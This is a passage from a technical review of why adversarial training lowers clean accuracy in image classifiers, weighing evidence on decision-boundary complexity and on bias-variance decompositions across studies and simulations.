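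2. Turn every linear function into a point whose coordinates are its slopes and its constant term. Functions that are never the largest correspond to points below the upper surface of the cloud, so they can be ignored.
3. The boundary lies where P = N. Count the edges on the upper surface of the combined cloud that join a point from P to a point from N. Each such edge corresponds to one piece of the boundary.

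For example, a small ReLU network can compute |x| + |y| − 1, which is zero on a diamond. This function is P − N, where P is the largest of x + y, x − y, −x + y and −x − y, and N is the constant 1. The four functions in P become the corners of a square at height 0, and N becomes a point at height 1 above its centre. These five points form a pyramid, and each of the four edges from its tip to its base corresponds to one side of the diamond.

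Piwek and colleagues applied the method to networks with two inputs and two hidden layers. One dataset had nine clusters in a three-by-three grid, and the other had points arranged in spirals. They compared normal training, training on randomly disturbed inputs, and adversarial training with the one-step attack. The results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations for the boundary pieces in brackets. The noise in the last column is random and stronger for the clusters than for the spirals.

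| Data | Training | Boundary pieces | Pieces of the whole function | Sum of squared weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Normal | 43 (5.3) | 190 | 57 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Clusters | Random noise | 41 (3.1) | 216 | 67 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Clusters | Adversarial | 36 (4.6) | 172 | 73 | 100% | 97.2% |
| Spirals | Normal | 377 (31) | 1,915 | 283 | 93.60% | 94.3% |
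| Spirals | Random noise | 272 (33) | 1,493 | 322 | 99.15% | 98.1% |
| Spirals | Adversarial | 259 (21) | 1,241 | 356 | 99.35% | 98.9% |

Adversarial training removed about 16% of the boundary pieces for the clusters and 31% for the spirals. Given the spread between runs, both reductions are probably real, but the small reduction from random noise on the clusters could be due to chance.

This result is a problem for the complex-boundary explanation, because the drawings with squares should work best in two dimensions. The drawings start from the simplest boundary that separates the points and show what the squares add to it. But normal training on the spirals didn't produce the simplest boundary. It left hundreds of pieces, many of them evidently unnecessary, since adversarial training fitted the spirals better with far fewer. Squares around the points can force a boundary to bend, but they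 also rule out any wiggle that would cut through a square.

On both datasets, the number of boundary pieces fell while the sum of squared weights, a common measure of how complex a network's function is, rose by more than a quarter.

These experiments can't explain the loss of accuracy on photographs, because adversarial training caused no such loss here. Clean accuracy stayed at 100% on the clusters and rose by almost six points on the spirals. The attack radius on the spirals was roughly the size of the gap between the classes. Piwek and colleagues tested robustness only with random noise, and they point out that the count ignores the length and arrangement of the pieces, so a gentle turn counts as much as a sharp one. The method is too slow for large networks, especially those with many inputs, so it can't be used to make the same comparison for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

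### Evidence for a more complex boundary

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones concluded in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022) that robust networks do learn more complex boundaries, meaning boundaries with more flat pieces. They worked out from the data where a robust boundary would have to bend, then checked what networks predict there, but they didn't count the pieces in trained networks.

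Take a training point x′ in d dimensions and its d nearest neighbours from another class. The convex hull of the neighbours is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. In the plane, the hull of two points is the line segment between them. Kienitz and colleagues define three distances, all in the ℓ2 norm:

- r′ is the distance from x′ to the convex hull.
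- r is the distance from x′ to the nearest single neighbour.
- R\* is the smallest r′ in the whole dataset.

If a flat boundary has all the neighbours on one side, it has their entire convex hull on that side. An attack of radius r′ can move x′ onto the hull, where the flat boundary misclassifies it. If r′ is less than half of r, the distance from x′ to its nearest neighbour, the balls of radius r′ around these two points don't overlap. Robustness at that radius then seems possible, but only if the boundary bends.

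In the three-point example, the class B point is 1 away from the line segment between the two class A points, so r′ is 1. It is √5 away from each class A point, so half of r is about 1.118. Since 1 is less than 1.118, the criterion correctly implies that a robust boundary needs a bend for radii from 1 up to 1.118.

But the boundary already has to bend beyond a radius of 0.5, because when every point has a ball around it, a flat boundary fails once the radius exceeds half of r′. The criterion gives a higher threshold because it moves only x′ and keeps its neighbours fixed. R\* is therefore a conservative threshold, and robust boundaries may have to bend at much smaller radii.

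Kienitz and colleagues calculated these distances for four image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. R is the smallest value of r in a dataset, so balls of radius less than R/2 around points of different classes do not overlap. Fashion consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | R/2 | R\* | Points where r′ is below R/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 2,501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 132 |
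| Fashion | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0 |

For MNIST and Fashion, the criterion doesn't show that a robust boundary needs any extra bends. For CIFAR-10 it identifies 132 critical points, each the point of a hull closest to some training image. That is about 0.03% of the 450,000 combinations of a training image and another class. If we compare r′ with half of each image's own r instead of R/2, the number rises to 26,608, or 5.9%.

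In 3,072 dimensions, the calculation uses the 3,072 nearest neighbours, and Kienitz and colleagues repeat it for each of the other classes. Each class has 5,000 training images, so these neighbours make up more than 60% of the class. The critical points are weighted averages of these neighbours, which probably explains why most critical points look like strongly blurred versions of the original picture, with no clearly recognisable object.

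Kienitz and colleagues then retrained the designs of thirteen published robust networks from scratch, without adversarial training. They checked whether each network gave a critical point the same class as the training image the point came from. In the four pairs of networks tabulated in the main paper, the robust networks did so at 79–94% of the critical points, compared with 50–62% for the retrained ones. The pattern was similar across all thirteen pairs. They infer that the robust networks had more complex boundaries, because keeping the original class at these points requires the boundary to bend.

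The inference is weaker than it sounds because the percentages may show little more than that the networks are robust. Critical points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1.375 of their original images, and a robust network is supposed to keep its prediction when an image changes slightly. Even a constant classifier, which has no boundary, would keep its prediction at 100% of the critical points.

The argument works if the network also classifies all the neighbours correctly. It then assigns one class to a point inside the hull and another to all the hull's corners, so its boundary there can't be flat. But the comparison doesn't include the networks' predictions on the neighbours. Normally trained networks also assigned the original class to half or more of the critical points, so by the same reasoning they already had many of these bends. And a bend in one neighbourhood makes the whole boundary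 more complex only if the boundary didn't already bend there. Kienitz and colleagues assume that local bends add to the complexity of the whole boundary, but acknowledge that the best overall boundary is generally unknown.

Another problem is that most of the critical points have no clear class. Kienitz and colleagues treat training on such points as a form of label noise, so keeping the original class there may not be correct.

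### Complexity of the function

In *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, Yin and Ruan tried to explain the accuracy loss by the complexity of the function a network computes. They started with the Fisher-Rao norm, which measures complexity through a network's outputs and so allows comparisons between different designs. They used it to bound Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A higher Rademacher complexity gives a weaker guarantee about performance on new data.

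The bounds contain a quantity called Γ, which is based on the largest difference, for each training image, between the score of the correct class and the score of any other class. This difference has one average over the images that the network classifies correctly and another over those it gets wrong. Γ is the first average divided by the second, minus 1. If the averages are 6 and 4, Γ is 0.5.

Yin and Ruan computed Γ for networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 5,000 units, and varied how much weight training gave to attacked images. Plotting one average against the other gave roughly straight lines, whose slopes imply a Γ of about 1 for normal training and 0.25 for full adversarial training, if we ignore any offset. Wider networks had a higher Γ, so adversarial training changes Γ in the same direction as making the network narrower. This is closer to the rival view than to the idea that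 adversarial training produces a more complex function.

The link with accuracy is less clear. Yin and Ruan compared Γ with the difference in clean loss between adversarially and normally trained networks, which they call the generalisation gap, although most researchers use that term differently. A higher Γ went with a larger difference after 10 epochs but a smaller one after 1,000. If Γ measured a kind of complexity that harms accuracy, this relationship should not reverse during training. Γ also depends only on the scores at training images, so it contains no information about the shape of the boundary between them.

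### Flat near the data, bent elsewhere

The conclusions of Paiton and Kienitz could both be true of the same boundary, although they sound incompatible. In the three-point example at a radius of 0.75, the robust V-shaped boundary is more complex than a straight line by the measure Kienitz and colleagues have in mind. But the V comes closest to the three points at (1, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), which are on its straight arms, where the curvature is zero. Its only bend is at (2, −1.5), at least 2.5 away from every point. Measuring curvature at the nearest boundary points, as Paiton and colleagues did, would not distinguish the V from the straight line.

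The radii also differ. Paiton and colleagues' 50-layer robust network was trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is below the R\* of 0.578 for CIFAR-10. By Kienitz and colleagues' criterion, robustness at that radius does not necessarily require extra bends, though bends might still be necessary if we put a ball of that radius around every point, since half of R\* is about 0.289. The usual ℓ∞ attack is much larger in ℓ2 terms, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

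The piece counts conflict more directly with Kienitz and colleagues' conclusion, because they cover the whole boundary and use the same definition of complexity. Adversarial training lowered these counts, but this was shown only in tiny networks with two inputs. None of these studies counted the pieces for networks trained on photographs, or measured how sharply those networks' boundaries turn far from the data. A robust CIFAR-10 network's boundary could therefore be flat near each image and still have more bends overall than a standard network's.

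The best available measurements suggest that adversarial training doesn't bend the boundary sharply around individual images, so if complex boundaries do explain the poor generalisation, the harmful bends must be somewhere else. They could be near the images that only the robust network gets wrong, which account for the loss of clean accuracy. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature only around images that both networks classified correctly, so they left these out.

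## Is the extra error variance or bias? The test on images

Yu and colleagues tested both explanations without examining any boundaries, by training networks on different sets of images and measuring how much their mistakes overlapped. Most of the error on clean test images was bias, which counts against the idea that the boundary bends around particular training images. However, as the perturbation radius ε increased, the variance rose and then fell, which neither explanation predicts.

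The test covers every test picture. Unlike the curvature measurements, it therefore includes the pictures that only the robust network gets wrong.

### Estimating bias and variance from two halves of the data

Bias and variance are averages over many possible training sets, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Yu and colleagues' approach builds on Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, who had estimated both quantities for normally trained networks. (The two papers share four authors. This is a different Yang from the one who measured the distances between classes.) For a given radius, the estimate goes like this:

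1. Split the training set at random into two halves of 25,000 pictures.
2. Train one network on each half, with the same design and settings.
3. Show both networks a clean test picture. Call their lists of class probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the correct label $y$.
4. Estimate the variance as $\tfrac12\|f_1-f_2\|^2$.
5. Average the two networks' squared errors and subtract the variance. What remains is the estimated bias.
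6. Average both estimates over all the test pictures.

Step 4 needs the factor of one half to estimate the variance correctly. Using each network's squared distance from the average of the two would give only $\tfrac14\|f_1-f_2\|^2$, which is too small because the two networks lie closer to their own average than to the average of all possible networks. Half of the variance would then be counted as bias, which would skew the test towards the rival explanation.

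Suppose the picture shows a cat. One network gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, and the other gives cat 0.3 and dog 0.7. They differ by 0.6 on each class, so the squared distance between them is 0.72, and the estimated variance is half that, 0.36. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.5. Subtracting the variance leaves an estimated bias of 0.14.

A little algebra shows what this bias measures. It always equals

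$$(y-f_1)\cdot(y-f_2),$$

which means multiplying the two networks' errors class by class and adding up the products. For the cat, that is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14. If one network is perfect on a picture, the estimated bias there is zero, however wrong the other one is. If both networks confidently call the cat a dog, the bias is 2 and the variance is 0. If one says dog and the other says deer, the bias and variance are both 1.

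Two networks are a small sample for estimating bias and variance on a single image, but the averages over the test set are fairly steady. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made separate estimates on two parts of the data, the estimates differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance. They also averaged over three random splits, so they trained six networks for each setting. Those networks were trained normally, and the estimates may be less steady for adversarially trained ones.

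### The experiments and four findings

Yu and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks at radii from 0 to 20/255. They also used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with radii from 0 to 16/255. A radius of 0 is normal training, so each series starts with a baseline that is more accurate than the robust networks. The main runs did not use early stopping, and the main measurements use clean test images.

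The table compares the two explanations' predictions with the results. "Complex boundary" here means the version of that explanation in which the boundary's bends depend on the training sample.

| | Complex boundary | Too much smoothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias as ε grows | adds little to the error | rises | rises throughout |
| Variance as ε grows | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
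| Radius with the highest variance | the largest | zero | near the robust interpolation threshold |
| Larger part of the error | variance | bias | bias |

The complex-boundary explanation correctly predicts the variance only at small radii. Limited capacity could explain why the variance falls at large radii, since a network that can no longer bend its boundary around every picture would lose the sample-specific bends. But it wouldn't explain the bias, which rises even at radii where the networks still fit their attacked training pictures almost perfectly, so the shared mistakes don't begin with a failure to fit.

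The smoothing explanation fits the bias better but gets the variance wrong at small radii. As the lasso showed, a method that discards most features may keep different ones when the training data changes. Mild adversarial training could likewise make each network give up a different set of fragile features, which might explain the mismatch in variance. Nobody has shown that this happens in these networks, though, and the simple comparison with shrinking every prediction doesn't allow for it.

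"Bias dominates" is also a claim about the whole error, whereas the dispute is about the *extra* error from adversarial training. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that normally trained networks usually have more bias than variance too. Suppose normal training gave a bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.03, and adversarial training gave 0.14 and 0.10. Bias would still be the larger part of the error, but variance would account for 0.07 of the 0.11 increase.

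Past the variance peak, variance falls as the radius grows, so any further increase in risk comes entirely from bias. At small radii both bias and variance are rising, and the division is less clear. Yu and colleagues plot their curves but do not tabulate them, so it is hard to say exactly what share of the extra error at a given radius is bias.

### Why variance might peak at the interpolation threshold

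The robust interpolation threshold is the smallest radius at which the network can no longer fit its attacked training set. In the main experiment, it was the radius at which robust training error passed 2%, or about 500 of the 25,000 images. The variance peaked near this radius.

A similar peak occurs in much simpler models, whose predictions vary most when they have just enough parameters to fit the data. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, and we measure it at x = 0 and x = 0.1 with an error of +1 or −1 each time. A straight line has two parameters, just enough to pass through both measurements. If the errors are +1 and −1, the line reaches −19 at x = 1, and if the signs are reversed, it reaches +19. A constant has only one parameter, so it can't fit both points, and it predicts 0 in both cases. A model with many parameters can fit both points with less extreme predictions if the training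 method tends to find solutions without steep slopes.

By analogy, an adversarially trained network near the threshold can only just fit the cubes around its training images. Few parameter settings achieve this, and which ones do may depend heavily on the training sample. At a larger radius, the network cannot fit all the cubes, and each image has less influence on the result. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a derivation for deep networks.

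Yu and colleagues compare their curves with earlier results on network width. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained 34-layer residual networks on halves of CIFAR-10, using normal rather than adversarial training, and varied their width from one eighth to four times the standard. As the networks got wider, bias fell, while variance rose and then fell. Raising the radius gives the same pattern as narrowing the network. This makes sense if what matters is how easily the network can fit what it is trained on.

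This pattern can produce *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. For example, if bias is 0.50, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12 at four increasing model sizes, and variance is 0.05, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.15, their sum is 0.55, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.27. The bump appears only if the variance peak is high enough. In the width experiments on CIFAR-10, bias was so much larger than variance that the total only fell. When Yang, Yu and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the variance rose and the bump appeared.

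### A peak without memorisation

The same paper contains a theoretical model that should make us cautious about reading too much into a variance peak. The inputs have d coordinates and the target is a linear function of them. A first layer takes p random combinations of the inputs and never changes. A second layer is fitted by regression with a penalty on large weights. In the limit of very large d, with far more training examples than coordinates and a penalty close to zero, the formulas depend only on the ratio γ = p/d. For γ up to 1, the bias is (1 − γ)² and the variance is γ(1 − γ):

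| p/d | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The variance peaks at p = d/2, but the model can't fit the target until p = d. So a variance peak doesn't have to occur at the interpolation threshold, and where the variance peaks in the image experiments is a separate empirical finding.

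The variance in this model comes entirely from the random first layer that each network starts with. The training sample adds none, because there are so many examples, with exact labels, that every sample leads to the same answer. A small first layer captures little of the target whichever random combinations it uses, and a large one captures nearly all of it. At sizes in between, the amount captured depends on which combinations are drawn.

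Adlam and Pennington point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that deep learning usually involves several sources of randomness. Two networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10 can differ in their initial parameters, the order of their training images and the random starts of the PGD attacks, as well as in the images themselves. The two-halves estimate counts the effects of all these differences as variance.

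If the estimate includes randomness unrelated to the sample, the variance due to the sample must be even smaller, which strengthens the case against sample-specific bends. But the rise in variance at small radii is then weaker evidence for such bends, because training near the threshold might be unstable. We could separate the two sources of variance by also training pairs of networks on the same half with different random choices, since any disagreement within a pair could not come from the sample.

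### Fresh noise and fixed noise

To find out what produces the variance peak, Yu and colleagues replaced the attacks with random noise. They either drew new noise every time a picture appeared in a training batch, or drew noise once for each picture and kept it throughout training. Only the redrawn noise reproduced the peak.

Both networks trained on noisy pictures, so noise alone can't explain the difference in their results. The difference comes from what each network had to fit. Over 200 epochs, a network with fresh noise trains on 200 versions of every picture and has to give them all the same label. Like adversarial training, but less strictly, this requires the network to be right in a neighbourhood of each picture. A network with fixed noise has only one version of each picture to fit. Large networks can memorise isolated points even when the points are very noisy, so with fixed noise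 they may never reach a threshold where fitting becomes difficult.

The result supports part of the original drawings. Requiring the network to classify a whole region around each training point correctly affects the variance in a way that merely moving the points does not. The peak also appears with random noise, which rarely points in the most harmful direction, so it doesn't require an attacker or depend on the network having to classify the worst corner of every cube correctly.

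### Early stopping, ℓ2 attacks and another loss

Early stopping lowered the variance and slightly raised the bias. So the last part of training seems to fit each network more closely to its particular sample, which makes the networks disagree more, and to remove a few of the mistakes they share.

These effects change the clean error in opposite directions, which is consistent with the very small late change in clean error that Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Networks learn some sample-specific detail late in training, as the complex-boundary explanation would suggest, but removing it doesn't restore the lost clean accuracy.

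Yu and colleagues found the same general pattern with ℓ2 attacks, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's region being a cube. They also repeated the analysis with cross-entropy in place of squared error. Cross-entropy also splits into bias and variance, but the average prediction must be defined differently. Yang, Yu and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescale the result so the probabilities add up to one. The bias is the loss of this average prediction, and the variance is the average amount by which the individual predictions' losses exceed that loss.

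The relative sizes of bias and variance can differ greatly between squared error and cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and the whole population is two networks, one giving the correct class a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001. Under squared error, the bias is 0.5 and the variance is 0.498. Under cross-entropy, the bias is 0.69, but the one confident mistake raises the variance to 2.76, four times the bias.

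When Yang, Yu and colleagues measured error with cross-entropy on normally trained networks, each trained on 10,000 images, the total error rose and then fell as the networks got wider. They associate that shape with variance being the larger part of the error. They also had no unbiased estimator for cross-entropy, and the one they used overestimates bias and underestimates variance. The rise and fall of the variance therefore seems a more robust finding than the dominance of bias, which depends more on how we measure error.

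### Shared doubt and shared mistakes

Squared error also penalises a correct answer given with low confidence. Suppose every network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 equally among the nine wrong classes. They all classify the picture correctly, but the squared error is 0.36 for the correct class and 0.04 for the other nine combined, so the bias is 0.40 and the variance is zero.

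Adversarially trained networks are less confident than normally trained ones, especially at radii where they can't fit their training set. Low confidence shared across networks could therefore account for part of the rise in bias and, through the effect described earlier, part of the fall in variance. It can't account for all of the rise in bias, because the clean error rate also rises, and that rate counts only wrong labels, regardless of confidence.

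A more direct test would be to count the test pictures that two networks, trained on separate halves of the data, both get wrong. If each network gets 15% wrong, the overlap should be about 2% of the test pictures if their errors are unrelated, and 15% if they make exactly the same errors. Some overlap is normal because blurred and mislabelled pictures are hard for every network, so the test should measure how much of the *increase* in errors after adversarial training falls on pictures that both networks get wrong.

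### A partial replication

Yu and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in March 2021, and others still cited it as one in late 2023. The earlier study of network width appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, so the basic method has been peer reviewed, though not for adversarial training.

The closest thing to a replication is another preprint, Liu (2023), *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, which split CIFAR-10 in two and trained 18-layer residual networks at radii from 1 to 20/255. Its training differed in that the learning rate rose and fell in a single cycle and the training pictures went through heavier random changes, including the erasure of small patches. With cross-entropy as the training loss, bias on clean pictures again rose steadily with the radius, and variance again rose and then fell, despite the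 different network and training recipe.

In a related experiment on the learning rate and random changes to images, Liu reports that variance is the larger part of the clean error. This contradicts the most relevant finding from Yu and colleagues.

The disagreement may come from the arithmetic. Liu's printed formula leaves out the squares, and without them bias and variance no longer add up to the total error. In the earlier example, three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average error is 0.5 and the average distance from the mean prediction is about 0.27. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a "bias" of 0.23, so variance looks larger than bias. With the squares, the bias is 0.25 and the variance only 0.11. If the squares are missing only from the printed formula and not from the calculation, they don't explain the disagreement, and the two results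 conflict.

Liu also trained networks with a different loss, which pulls the raw score for the correct class towards a fixed number M and the other scores towards zero. These networks had extremely low variance at every radius, and their bias hardly changed as the radius grew. They were slightly less accurate on clean images than networks trained with cross-entropy, but more accurate under attack.

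Low confidence may again be responsible, so the choice of loss may not remove the whole problem. If M were 1, a network that reached its target exactly would give the correct class a softmax probability of only 0.23, leaving its predictions little room to vary. Liu argues that the loss works by keeping the scores small, and that robust networks need less confidence.

Later theory gives a reason why adversarial training might reduce variance, though only in a linear model. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) analyses a two-step version of adversarial training for linear regression in which only s of the true weights are nonzero. Because the method identifies which weights are zero and stops estimating them, the variance of the (suitably scaled) estimate approaches σ²s as the number of examples grows, where σ² is the noise variance.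 With 100 weights of which 5 are nonzero, that is 5σ², compared with 100σ² if all of them were nonzero.

In this setting the variance falls without an increase in bias, at least in the limit, unlike in the result on photographs. But the theorem needs a radius that shrinks as the data grows, faster than 1/√n and slower than 1/n. If it shrinks as $n^{-3/4}$, for example, going from 10,000 to a million examples reduces it from 0.001 to about 0.00003. Image classifiers have to withstand attacks of the same size however many pictures they train on.

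### Attacked and corrupted pictures

The rising bias and the variance peak appear on clean test images. Yu and colleagues found that the curves change shape under adversarial attack at test time, and also on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with fifteen kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and bad weather.

A normally trained network gets almost every attacked picture wrong, so its error under attack starts near the maximum and has to fall as training makes it more robust. In Liu's cross-entropy experiments, tested with attacks of radius 8/255, bias under attack fell rapidly at small training radii and then levelled off. The same networks' bias on clean pictures rose.

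A little adversarial training can also improve accuracy on corrupted pictures. Liu lists a normally trained network with 95.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 74.6% on corrupted ones. With ℓ∞ adversarial training at a small radius, accuracy falls to 93.3% on clean pictures but rises to 82.7% on corrupted ones. Total error on the corrupted pictures therefore falls, so bias and variance can't both rise on them between normal training and that radius.

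So the finding that bias grows with the radius applies only to clean test images, and can't be a general description of what adversarial training does to a network. Clean images are the right ones for explaining lost clean accuracy, but results on them don't settle what causes the robust generalisation gap.

The halved training sets may also affect where the variance peaks. A network trained on 25,000 pictures instead of 50,000 has fewer cubes to fit, so it can probably still fit them at a larger radius. With the full training set, the threshold should be at a smaller radius, and the variance peak may move with it. We can't tell from these curves alone which side of the peak a standard network trained on all 50,000 pictures at 8/255 would be on.

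### A complex rule that every sample misses

The experiments count most strongly against the explanation that the boundary changes shape from one training sample to the next. As the constructed tasks suggested, complexity could still be the cause of the extra error if every network misses the same robust rule.

For example, separating cats from dogs robustly might require a boundary with a thousand bends, and both networks in a pair might learn only the hundred easiest. Both would then misclassify photographs that depend on the other nine hundred, as would a pair whose training kept the boundary too smooth.

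The networks could have very crooked boundaries and still have low variance. Two halves of CIFAR-10 contain different photographs of cats and dogs, but many of those photographs are alike. If both halves force the boundary to bend in the same places, and those bends misclassify the same kinds of new picture, that error is also bias. The calculation uses only the predictions on the test pictures, so it can't show what path the boundary takes between them.

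Changing the training and measuring again can distinguish some of these possibilities. If the networks miss the rule because they have seen too few images, more images should lower the bias, even without labels. If they can't represent the rule, making them wider should help. Pre-training on another dataset might help them find useful features they don't learn from 25,000 images. If the bias persisted through all these changes, the training method would be a more likely cause than a shortage of data or capacity.

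## Does the two-dimensional picture hold in high dimensions?

Yu and colleagues also tested the two-dimensional picture of points and squares directly, by training networks on randomly generated points and measuring bias and variance as the squares grew. In two dimensions the variance only rose, whereas on photographs it rose and then fell. The fall appeared in simulations with ten or more dimensions, so they concluded that the two-dimensional picture is a poor guide to image classifiers. That is probably right, but the attacks also became stronger relative to the task as the number of dimensions grew, which weakens the comparison.

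### The box simulations

In the two-dimensional version, both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and the class is the sign of $x_1-x_2$. The true boundary is therefore the diagonal line $x_1=x_2$. Yu and colleagues kept a strip around this line empty by drawing points evenly from the region where

$$|x_1-x_2|\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2},\qquad \gamma=\tfrac14 .$$

Each training set had 20 points. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units and was trained for 2,000 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack, with radii from 0 to 0.5. Bias and variance were measured on 10,000 new points.

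As on photographs, bias rose with the radius and was larger than variance. (The paper states in one sentence that bias is not larger in two dimensions, but this seems to be a slip, since it contradicts the previous sentence and the paper's summary table.) Variance kept rising up to the largest radius, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the sample-specific bends in their drawing.

For example, the training point (0.2, 0) belongs to the positive class, but at radius 0.3 its square reaches (−0.1, 0.3), well inside the negative class. A network that labels the whole square positive will misclassify new points near that corner, while a network trained on a sample with a negative point there instead will probably classify them correctly.

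For d dimensions, the class is the sign of the sum of the coordinates. The empty region is now a slab around a flat surface, and the points satisfy

$$\frac{|x_1+\dots+x_d|}{\sqrt d}\;\ge\;\gamma .$$

Yu and colleagues tested fifteen different numbers of dimensions between 2 and 50, using ten training points per dimension and keeping the other settings the same. The variance peak was absent with five or fewer dimensions but present with ten or more, where all four findings on photographs also held.

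### Attack strength changes along with dimension

Yu and colleagues used the same radii in every dimension, but how strong an attack is at a given radius depends on the dimension. They don't calculate the difference, though it can be worked out from their definitions.

An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can change every coordinate by up to ε. In the plane it can change $x_1-x_2$ by up to 2ε, so the true line is safe for every possible point only while 2ε is less than γ/√2, which limits ε to γ/(2√2), or about 0.088. In d dimensions the attack can change the sum of the coordinates by up to dε. The absolute value of that sum is at least γ√d, so the limit on ε is γ/√d, or about 0.056 in 20 dimensions.

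The definition of the gap changes too. In Euclidean distance, the nearest points are 0.125 from the true line in the two-dimensional version and 0.25 from the true surface in the general version. With d = 2, the general formula gives a limit of 0.177, twice the value for the two-dimensional experiment.

The table compares five of the dimensions. The fourth column is the largest radius, 0.5, divided by the limit. The fifth is the share of inputs that an attack of radius 0.5 can push across the true boundary.

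| Dimensions | Training points | True boundary safe up to | Largest radius as a multiple of this | Inputs that can be pushed across | Variance peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.088 | 5.7 | 70% | No |
| 5 | 50 | 0.112 | 4.5 | 92% | No |
| 10 | 100 | 0.079 | 6.3 | 99% | Yes |
| 20 | 200 | 0.056 | 8.9 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| 50 | 500 | 0.035 | 14.1 | over 99.9% | Yes |

The simulations with a peak all have a higher multiple, as well as a higher dimension, than those without one. The multiple is at most 5.7 in every dimension up to five and at least 6.3 from ten upwards. The peak might therefore be missing in two dimensions only because the attacks there stopped too soon.

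The size of the errors gives this some support. A network that always gives both classes a probability of one half has a squared error of 0.25 for each class, or 0.5 in total. In the published plots, the total error climbs by the end of the range to roughly 0.12 in two dimensions, 0.25 in five, and about 0.5 in nine or more. The networks in nine or more dimensions were therefore doing about as badly as if they always predicted one half, while those in two dimensions still classified most new points correctly. Variance tends to fall once networks predict one half for every point, because their predictions are then all the same.

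In the plane, too, a large enough radius forces networks to stop separating the classes. At radius 1, every training point's square contains the origin, where no network can do better than give each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. Giving that answer everywhere achieves the lowest possible adversarial loss. The variance then comes only from uneven class counts and equals 0.5/n for n training points, which is 0.025 for the 20 points in the plane and 0.0025 for the 200 points in 20 dimensions. In the plane, 0.025 would be a fall only if the variance at radius 0.5 is higher than that. The variance at radius 0.5 is less than half of the total error, so it must be below about 0.06.

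However, a short range of radii can't be the full explanation. On photographs the variance peaked near the robust interpolation threshold, beyond which the network can no longer fit its attacked training set. In the plane that threshold can't be much above 0.2, because any boundary must cross at least one square in each overlapping pair from opposite classes. A rough calculation suggests that about half of all samples contain such a pair at a radius of 0.2, and that a typical sample contains about five at 0.3. The simulation therefore continued far beyond the threshold, and the variance kept rising.

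In eight dimensions, the limit is γ/√8, which is again 0.088, so the attacks are as strong relative to the gap as in the plane. But the total error was roughly 0.4, more than three times as high as in the plane. Dimension, or something other than the size of the gap that changes with it, therefore also affects the error. For example, the training set is four times as large in eight dimensions, and an average point is closer to the true boundary in ℓ∞ distance.

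The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Yu and colleagues draw. Their two-dimensional simulation does not reproduce the peak near the threshold, but it doesn't show that the variance would never fall. Running the two-dimensional simulation with radii up to 1, or scaling the gap so that the limit is the same in every dimension, would help separate the effect of dimension from that of attack strength.

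### Squares that spill over and cubes that do not

Geometry gives another reason to distrust the drawing, independent of the variance peak. The squares cover a large part of the space that new points come from in two dimensions, but the corresponding cubes cover almost none of it in many dimensions.

A square of radius $\varepsilon$ that lies inside the input space covers a fraction $\varepsilon^2$ of it, and a cube in $d$ dimensions covers $\varepsilon^d$. At radius 0.3 in the plane, each square covers up to 9% of the space, so 20 squares can together cover most of it. At radius 0.2 in 20 dimensions, each cube covers about one part in $10^{14}$. The two attacks are about equally strong relative to the gap, at 3.4 and 3.6 times the limit, but a new point often falls inside some training point's square in the plane and practically never falls inside a training point's cube in 20 dimensions.

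The fraction of the square that crosses into the other class also shrinks in higher dimensions. For the training point (0.2, 0) at radius 0.3, about 7% of the square belongs to the other class. A similar point in 20 dimensions has coordinates that add up to 1.2, just outside the slab. At radius 0.2, an attacker can lower that sum by 4, so the worst corner of the cube lies deep inside the other class. But at a random point in the cube, the changes to the coordinates mostly cancel, so fewer than five in a million such points belong to the other class.

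In two dimensions, keeping the boundary out of the square around each training point can directly cause mistakes on new points. In many dimensions, the same requirement affects new points only indirectly, through how the network classifies the space between the cubes. A boundary could bend around the worst corner of every cube and still misclassify hardly any new points, although real networks may learn boundaries that bend more than necessary.

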